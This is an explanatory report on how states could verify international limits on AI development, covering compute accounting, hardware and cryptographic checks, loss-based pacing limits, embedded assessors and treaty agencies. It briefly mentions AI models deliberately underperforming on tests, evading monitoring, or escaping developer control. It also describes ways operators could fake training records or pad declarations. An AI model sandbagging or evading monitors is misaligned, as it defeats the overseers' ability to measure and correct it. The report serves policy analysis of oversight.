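A false training record can pass a check that re-runs only some of its segments. Suppose an operator joins the first half of a permitted training run to the second half of a forbidden one. If the combined record has 10,000 segments, only the one at the join is false, and 300 random checks have a 3 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test on every segment that takes little compute, such as checking for sudden jumps in the weights.

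An operator could also submit a program that appears to train a model but actually copies finished weights hidden in the training data. Rerunning the program would reproduce the declared result perfectly. To guard against this, the verifier can inspect the program, require verifiably random starting weights and a random data order, and test whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the data it has just processed. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible in much reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data as it trains.

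A subtler way to hide work is to pad the declaration. If an operator declares the same job twice, or adds pointless calculations that it never runs, the declared work will seem to explain chip time that really went to something else. Baker and colleagues consider pointless calculations the hardest kind of padding to detect. Padding matters because the search for unrecorded work depends on an accurate total for the recorded work.

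### Chips, separate devices or mathematical proofs

Newer AI chips already include a feature called confidential computing. The owner of a model and the owner of a test each encrypt what they have and send it to the chip. The chip decrypts both only inside a protected area, where it runs a program both sides have approved, and then signs the result with its private key. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used such methods to run agreed code on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach is ready for commercial models but would not rely on it against an attack by the United States or China.

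The security record supports that caution. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but others are permanent. A state would also have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed.

Separate devices avoid much of this problem because engineers can build them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. But they observe the chips only from outside. Taps on the links between individual chips would be the most informative, but Baker and colleagues warn that fitting them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

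A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a calculation on hidden data gave the stated result. Anyone can check it without seeing the data, so the sealed room would no longer be necessary. But the proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a research system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. By a rough calculation, the same chip could process those tokens without a proof in about half a second.

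Sampling makes even this overhead tolerable, since three chips could produce 300 such proofs a day. If the computing time per proof keeps rising only with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need about 28 chips. But existing systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation, which doesn't exactly match what the chips did, and they usually reveal the model's design. A proof also can't show that the operator recorded all its work.

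| Source of assurance | Cost | Maturity | Whom a state must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Low if the chips have them, but about $120 billion to replace 4 million that don't | On sale, with a record of security flaws | The companies that design and make the chips |
| Separate devices | Target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally 1% | Many components exist, but no complete system | Its own computers, the shared optical parts and the guards |
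| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 13 minutes of chip time for each small check | Research software | The mathematics, the proof software and whoever records the hashes |

The devices and the proofs would complement each other. Taps can establish what the operator has committed to, and proofs could later replace the most sensitive step in the sealed room, where the verifier's computer handles the operator's secrets.

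### A data centre that both sides control

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes moving the checking to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The operator's equipment would produce hashes during normal work, using either confidential computing or new network devices. The operator would later send encrypted data to the neutral site. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the hashes and test whether the work had followed the rules, and each side would see only the result.

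The site would also protect the verifier's secrets. A test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

A single site is easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre, but a break-in at that site could expose secrets from all the parties. Cankaya prefers rooms on the operator's premises because confidential data then never leaves the building, even encrypted. The drawback is that the verifier's equipment handles secrets in more rooms.

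Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so within five years if they made a serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training across small sites with little loss and that a treaty may have to cover secret military work. The estimate is still an expert judgement about a system that nobody has built, and it depends on governments choosing to pay for the work and let a rival inspect their hardware.

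### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough by itself to check both declared and undeclared work.

| Layer | How it exposes a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of their work | A capable state may break them |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match the declared work | The best positions are hard to reach |
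| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-execution | Declared work doesn't explain the chips' activity | Imprecise readings leave room for hidden work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report it | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the records | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Agencies may be unable to share their evidence |

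If six layers of checks each miss half of all violations and fail independently, the chance that all six miss the same violation is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. Together they would catch about 98.4 percent of violations.

In practice, layers share weaknesses, and a clever cheat would look for them. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and perhaps intelligence at the same time. If those three layers always failed together, they would count as one, and the chance of missing a violation would rise to 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If the three technical layers also failed together, for instance because they all used the same faulty analysis software, the chance would rise to 25 percent.

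The connections between layers can also help the verifier. An operator needs engineers to tamper with chips or taps, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that the personnel layers strengthen the technical ones as well as producing evidence of their own.

### Which parts exist

The table combines the accounts of Cankaya, Baker and colleagues and Harack.

| Part | Built or tested | Still missing |
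|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and used in the demonstration with Anthropic | Assurance against attacks by a great power |
| Exact re-runs of inference | Tested on several families of open models | Fast software imitation of the chips |
| Re-execution of training | Limited experiments | Proven defences against fake records |
| Network taps | In everyday use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A hashing tap that rivals have built and attacked |
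| Sealed room | Nuclear researchers developed similar systems for checking warheads | A version for AI |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Shown on models with up to 13 billion weights | Exact proofs for frontier models |
| Neutral data centre | Design only | A detailed plan and a site |

The individual parts are therefore further along than the system. The separate devices could be ready soonest. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Cankaya also wants deployment to take weeks or months, but this is a design requirement, not a forecast. The paper leaves basic questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

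Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for tamper-resistant devices that would monitor AI chips, and expected another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware-based methods in general. At $40,000 a chip, the price used in the earlier example, the 2024 grants would have bought about 100 chips.

They recommend running pilot projects first, then having the best available hackers attack the system, and mass-producing it only after that. The hacking stage is likely to take the longest to do well. Cankaya points out that a state could secretly build a replica of the system, practise on it, and then use only the methods that had worked reliably, so the hackers testing the system would have to find those methods first.

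## What should developers report, and who can check the reports?

The checks in the previous sections can confirm what developers declare, but an agreement must first specify what they have to declare. The size of each large training run used to be the obvious choice. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ operations, the cap used in the first section, as a starting point for California's AI law, SB 53. In December 2026, the company released figures that make a rule based on training-run size look much weaker.

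### Frontier models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule that began at 10²⁶ would have missed these models, although some of them advanced the frontier when they came out. His colleague Sam McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

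A threshold ten times lower would require a much more complete chip register. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so about 790 missing chips could finish one within a year, compared with 7,900 for the old threshold. In a country with a million chips, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of them.

Outsiders have little chance of learning exactly how much compute developers use to train their models. Our World in Data notes that the research group Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of the models it counts as notable, including many of the newest leading ones. Epoch's highest estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Anyone enforcing a compute threshold would therefore need the developer's own records.

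backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small, unmonitored clusters can train dangerous models, publishing the advances would help secret projects. Vladimir Nesov replied that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, and the strongest may have used more. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then could reproduce it with 10²⁶. If he is right, the old threshold would only just catch a copy of that model, and another year of better methods would take the copy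 below it.

Compute still matters for research, however, even if it no longer says much about a particular model. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

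Labour includes the work of AI agents as well as people. Halving research compute would slow progress by about 27 percent, since 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. The exponents are rough, but with other values, researchers would still have to wait when they have more ideas than they have chips to test them.

A cap on single runs does not limit this research, because a developer could keep every run under the threshold and still use all its chips to develop better models. At the speed assumed in the first section, 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for twelve runs of 10²⁶ or 126 runs of 10²⁵. An agreement could instead limit the total compute used to improve AI, but the verifier would then need an account of all the developer's chip time.

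### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on the models themselves. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast quantity of text. Pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, then

loss = average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the test

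A model that always gave the correct token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50 percent its loss would be 0.69. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its models on computer code held back from training.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He asks developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI,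 such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Loss has an advantage over a compute threshold because it falls when developers find better algorithms as well as when they use more chips. Developers can also forecast loss and monitor it during a run, so they could stop before crossing a limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

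Kaplan replied in December with three objections. The most serious is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes his comparisons between OpenAI models, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives their approximate losses. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines the results of many tests.

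| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have missed most of the company's progress in that period.

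Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. They would want their models to look worse than they are, whereas the danger with an ordinary test is that companies inflate their scores. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign every Z a probability of zero, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its loss would be infinite too. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require someone to read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to reveal hidden capabilities. Some cases would be unclear even then. For example, a company might have honest reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, which could also worsen the official figure.

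The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting period finding better ways to train.

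Larsen and colleagues call such a store of unused progress an overhang. If someone broke the agreement or stole the new methods, development could jump ahead quickly. They still think a loss limit would do more good than harm, because the delay is valuable in itself and the companies could later extend the rule to other kinds of training. But they doubt it would be enough alone, since existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They prefer limits on research compute, though Larsen co-wrote the main proposal for those and so is not a neutral judge.

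Losses per token are hard to compare across companies because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Anthropic's models, for example, use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. The second would seem to have reached Pachocki's danger zone and the first only GPT-4's level. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies.

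A foreign verifier could use such a test in the sealed room described in the previous section. The verifier would supply secret text, the operator would supply the model, and only one number would leave the room. It would be harder to show that the operator had submitted its best model.

Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. These last three are closer to the dangers than loss is, but harder to turn into a rule. A developer learns a model's final capability only after training it, and a model may deliberately do badly in a test. METR's quarterly update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

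### Measuring AI-run research

Anthropic published figures on its own research in September 2026, five days after Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. This result attracted the most attention, and Campbell (2026) put it in the headline of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, AI moves from helping to leading when it starts to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

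A limit on AI-run research would need a measure like this, but the 26 percent figure is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A company subject to a 25 percent limit could meet it by changing the rater's instructions, or by having an employee approve each decision without thinking about it. Oversight of agents has a similar weakness, because a log can record that a person approved an agent's action but not whether the person understood it.

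Compute allocation is easier to check. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and an outsider can compare the reported total with the chip register and the power meters. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests other indicators, such as how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of staff. None tracks automation perfectly, so the paper recommends using several. Some may be too sensitive to publish, so companies might share those only with governments or auditors.

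### An account of all the chip time

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for reporting compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to shift compute from making AI more capable to serving customers and safety work. A company would show that it had done so in four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the record includes the code and data. For inference, it includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. If an AI agent started a job, the record identifies the agent.
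2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human staff then sort the workloads into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much of its equipment was idle.
3. **Publication.** It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its likely error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
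4. **Audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their example of a company that is not yet holding back looks like this.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66 percent if it includes the customer data that goes into training. In the example of a company that has slowed down, it takes 20 percent and customers get 51 percent. By Tadepalli's formula, the cut from 66 to 20 percent would reduce the rate of progress to about 58 percent of its previous level if research labour stayed the same. But AI agents also add labour, and if they multiplied it by 2.7, progress would return to its previous rate.

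Percentages also don't show how much capabilities work a company does. A company that cut this work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute while growing to 3.3 times as many chips would still do as much of it as before. An agreement between states would therefore have to limit chip-hours as well as shares, and the verifier would need the chip register to confirm the total.

The 30 project descriptions should expose large misstatements. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work is actually capabilities work, the chance that the sample includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only 1 percent is mislabelled, the chance falls to 26 percent. But the sample helps only if readers can recognise capabilities work from a company's own description of it.

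Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about capabilities work that is done on computers outside the log or put in the wrong category. Neither requires an outright lie, and a company can drift into favourable classifications without intending to. Plenty of compute is available outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A company's own reports cannot show what a friendly firm was doing on its behalf.

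Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure, though nobody has yet tried the method on a company that wanted to cheat. If the error is 6 percent of the company's compute, a developer with a million chips could hide the equivalent of 60,000, enough to do 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. Under a 20 percent limit on capabilities work, it could use 26 percent of its compute for that work. An audit with this much error couldn't rule out a single large training run, but it could confirm that a company had moved most of its chips to other work.

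Penalties would give executives a reason to get the figures right. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it into financial statements or a law with serious penalties. A chief executive who might be liable for a false figure would probably order internal checks. Penalties would be less effective if the executive's own government had ordered the deception.

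### What counts as capabilities work?

The classification step depends on separating safety work from capabilities work, which nobody can do precisely. For example, an experiment that teaches a model to admit when it is unsure makes the model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen would count this as capabilities work because their category covers anything that improves capabilities, even if it also has safety benefits.

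Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would slow AI progress if companies cut the work it covers, that companies could not escape by relabelling their projects, and that experts could apply with similar results. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but the company would then have no reason to spend its remaining compute on safety, and the public might lose access to its models. They think public access is valuable because it spreads power and keeps people informed about what AI can do.

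They therefore propose exemptions for narrow kinds of safety research and product development, and count doubtful cases as capabilities work. This would lose some useful research, but wrongly exempting capabilities work could let the race continue under the label of safety or product development. They would drop one or both exemptions if these caused too many disputes. This approach makes sense for slowing AI down, but it would penalise a company whose safety work resembled capabilities research.

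Their definition also puts little emphasis on activities that use little compute. This keeps the accounts manageable and is harmless for most purposes. It works less well for a limit on AI-run research, because a small experiment might reveal a method that makes every later training run more efficient, and the accounts would record only the compute the experiment used.

Governments would also face the problem that the classifier needs enough detail about a project to judge it. A description such as "research on reliability" is too vague to be useful, but a rival might learn from a full description which line of research is working.

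### Reporting incidents

Other governments would not learn from regular accounts that an AI system had attacked a computer network or escaped its developer's control. Some American states already require incident reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York's law will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

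A treaty could copy these deadlines, but 15 days is a long time in AI development. If an incident happened on the first day of a 29-day training run, the run could be half finished before anyone outside the company heard about it. The criteria for who must report can also leave gaps. A compute threshold can miss capable models, as McCandlish pointed out, and a revenue test would miss a military laboratory that sells nothing.

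The state laws also require developers to report to their own authorities. Under an international agreement, the government that received a report would have to pass it on to its rivals, and it might hesitate to admit that one of its most advanced systems was out of control. The agreement would need to specify which incidents a state must share and within how many hours.

### Assessors inside the company

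Embedded assessors could check all of these reports. Anthropic committed in September to admitting them, and OpenAI followed with its own arrangements in November. The table draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
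| Access | Similar to an employee's for METR | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's first large study from inside Anthropic began on 12 August 2026, before the company announced these terms, and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR relied on the records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

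The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on the AECI scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

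METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that it was uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. An employee may prepare ten experiments in an afternoon and then wait days for the chips to run them.

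METR says faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli believes research compute explains much of it. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. When he counts those extra chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This dispute affects the design of an agreement, because the more the acceleration depends on research compute, the more a limit on that compute would slow it.

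METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say where they mattered. But readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

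The access was still useful. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. A separate document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

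An earlier review had found more basic faults. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. The company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and the survey was too small to prove much. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Without an outside reviewer, the weak argument would probably have gone unnoticed because its conclusion was right.

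In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers METR's central finding significant despite the gaps. That seems fair for the public, which would otherwise have only the company's word, but a rival government would want more evidence.

### If the assessor served a foreign state

If a Chinese official joined METR's team at Anthropic, and an American official joined a similar team at a Chinese developer, the redactions would lose most of their purpose. Anthropic let METR's staff see sensitive material on the understanding that they would not publish it, but the Chinese official could take it to Anthropic's competitors. The sealed room described in the previous section can keep a model's weights from leaking, but an official could still remember a training method that fits in one sentence.

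Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in arms control, and it is severe here because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is improving would often help a rival catch up. Anthropic would probably exclude a foreign assessor from the meetings and records that made METR's work informative. An assessor from a third country would be less threatening to both sides, although either might suspect that the other had recruited the assessor.

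Voluntary access would also not be enough. METR accepted that Anthropic could refuse its requests, and both had an interest in keeping the relationship going. A treaty would have to list the records and staff that an assessor had a right to access, and treat a refusal as a violation. The company's own government would have to enforce those rights, even when its security services objected.

States could ask the foreign assessor to check only whether a company's capabilities work had stayed below an agreed number of chip-hours, rather than estimate how fast the company is improving. The company's log would supply the figures, hashes would prevent later changes, and trusted computers could re-run a sample of the work and return a simple verdict. A domestic assessor with fuller access could decide whether doubtful cases count as capabilities work, if the foreign state could observe how that assessor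 reached its decisions.

A direct limit on acceleration would be much harder to enforce. If an agreement allowed companies to improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the old rate, one government could claim compliance and the other a breach using the same data, because METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Such an estimate would be better used as a reason to ask for a closer look at the company's chip-hours.

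## Who would run an international verification regime?

An assessor sent into a foreign AI company needs someone to choose the site, secure the right of entry and act on the findings. Two rival governments could arrange this between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, or many governments could share the work. Only the treaty agency in the table exists as a full legal text, so the other columns describe how those designs would probably work.

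| | Mutual US-China inspection | Treaty agency | Network of national institutes | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Two states | Any state that joins | States with a competent AI institute | States whose regulation meets a standard |
| Access | Sites that the two governments agree on | Declared sites, plus challenge inspections | Each institute examines its own companies | Auditors examine the national regulator |
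| Voting | None, since each side judges for itself | Majority of a council | Usually consensus | Vote of the certifying body |
| Secrets | Exposed to one rival | Exposed to international staff | Stay in the home country | Stay mostly with the regulator |
| Response to a violation | The other side resumes development | Council recommends sanctions | Partners stop accepting the institute's results | Loss of trade in chips and AI products |

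### Designs without a world inspectorate

Mutual inspection would be the quickest to arrange, because only two governments would have to agree and neither would have to accept an outsider's verdict. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that the two could check each other without revealing secrets, using the methods described earlier for computing on private data.

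Mutual inspection between the United States and China would not cover developers in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement could therefore begin with mutual inspection, but would need more than that to last.

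A network of national institutes would build on bodies that already test AI models, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. Under an agreement with the Australian government, Anthropic will carry out joint safety evaluations with it, alongside institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the Lowy Institute. Companies might accept this design most easily, since they would show their secrets only to their own country's institute. But Beijing has little reason to believe an American institute that clears an American model. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside verification. To a rival state, a report from the developer's government is not much better. Foreign observers could attend the tests, but they would then see some of the secrets the design was meant to keep from other countries.

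*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries that regulate their AI companies to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. Customs officers could apply the penalty without waiting for a new vote on sanctions. Losing access to chips would harm a small country immediately. The United States and China would be much harder to punish, because few countries could afford to stop trading with either.

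Certification also depends on the quality of the regulator. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail, cautions that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law. It offers civil nuclear power as a more hopeful case, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies inside Party-led ministries. However, those inspections cover civilian facilities that China has offered to open, whereas a large AI cluster may also do military work.

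### MIRI's draft agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Article III of the draft gives the agency three organs.

| Organ | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of the Parties | Every member state, with one vote each | Sets policy and the budget, elects ten Council members |
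| Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | Approves challenge inspections, appoints and can dismiss the Director-General |
| Technical Secretariat | Staff under a Director-General | Tracks chips, verifies their use, oversees research controls and analyses intelligence |

The great powers get permanent seats on the Council but no veto. A challenge inspection needs eight of the 15 votes, so eight elected members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese site even if all five permanent members objected. This would avoid the deadlock that protected Syria in the Security Council, but it also gives the United States and China a strong reason not to sign.

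The Director-General would have unusual power over the rules. If delay would be dangerous, he or she could immediately change the compute threshold, the size of cluster that the treaty covers or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If Council members did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to keep a rule that binds every AI laboratory in the member states. The drafters had reason to allow quick changes, because a better training method can make a threshold obsolete within months, but a legislature that had ratified one threshold might still object to being bound by another.

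Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, revised the arrangement in their later paper. Their Executive Council begins with only the United States and China and may add other states. This reflects the two countries' power, but if the two-member Council decided by majority, either member could block an inspection of itself. The paper therefore proposes supporting each country's independent efforts to verify the other's compliance, which brings the design closer to mutual inspection supplemented by an agency.

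#### Monitoring the chips

MIRI's draft would let countries keep using AI chips if the agency could confirm that the work was permitted. This would give them a reason to join, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by allowing civil nuclear power under safeguards. The rules cover clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. MIRI expects current remote monitoring to have security holes, so inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously, or the chips would have to stay off until better technology was ready.

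Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². At the chip speed assumed in the first section, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the prohibited level, so the exemption for small clusters is fairly safe on its own. But 100,000 chips would reach it in seven hours. An inspector who arrived the next day would be too late, so large sites need constant monitoring. Because the ban starts at such a low level, the chip register is also much harder to keep: as few as 79 missing chips could finish a forbidden run within a year. In a country with a million chips, the agency would have to account for more than 99.99 percent of them.

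The agency could use different methods at different sites. A data centre previously used to train frontier models might get the strictest monitoring, while a military or intelligence site might get less intrusive monitoring. Governments are unlikely to accept the treaty without this flexibility, but the less strictly monitored sites would be an obvious place to hide work, and the arrangement will look unfair if powerful members are monitored less intrusively than others.

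A bigger difficulty is that a chip running a permitted model may now be doing forbidden research, so the agency would have to read or classify what the model was working on. When MIRI wrote the draft in August 2025, it judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, and that the agency could therefore concentrate on stopping new training. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. MIRI anticipated in its commentary that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

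#### Twenty challenge inspections a year

*Article X* sets out how the agency would investigate undeclared sites. A member state can ask for a challenge inspection, or the agency's analysts can bring their own evidence to the Council. After the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

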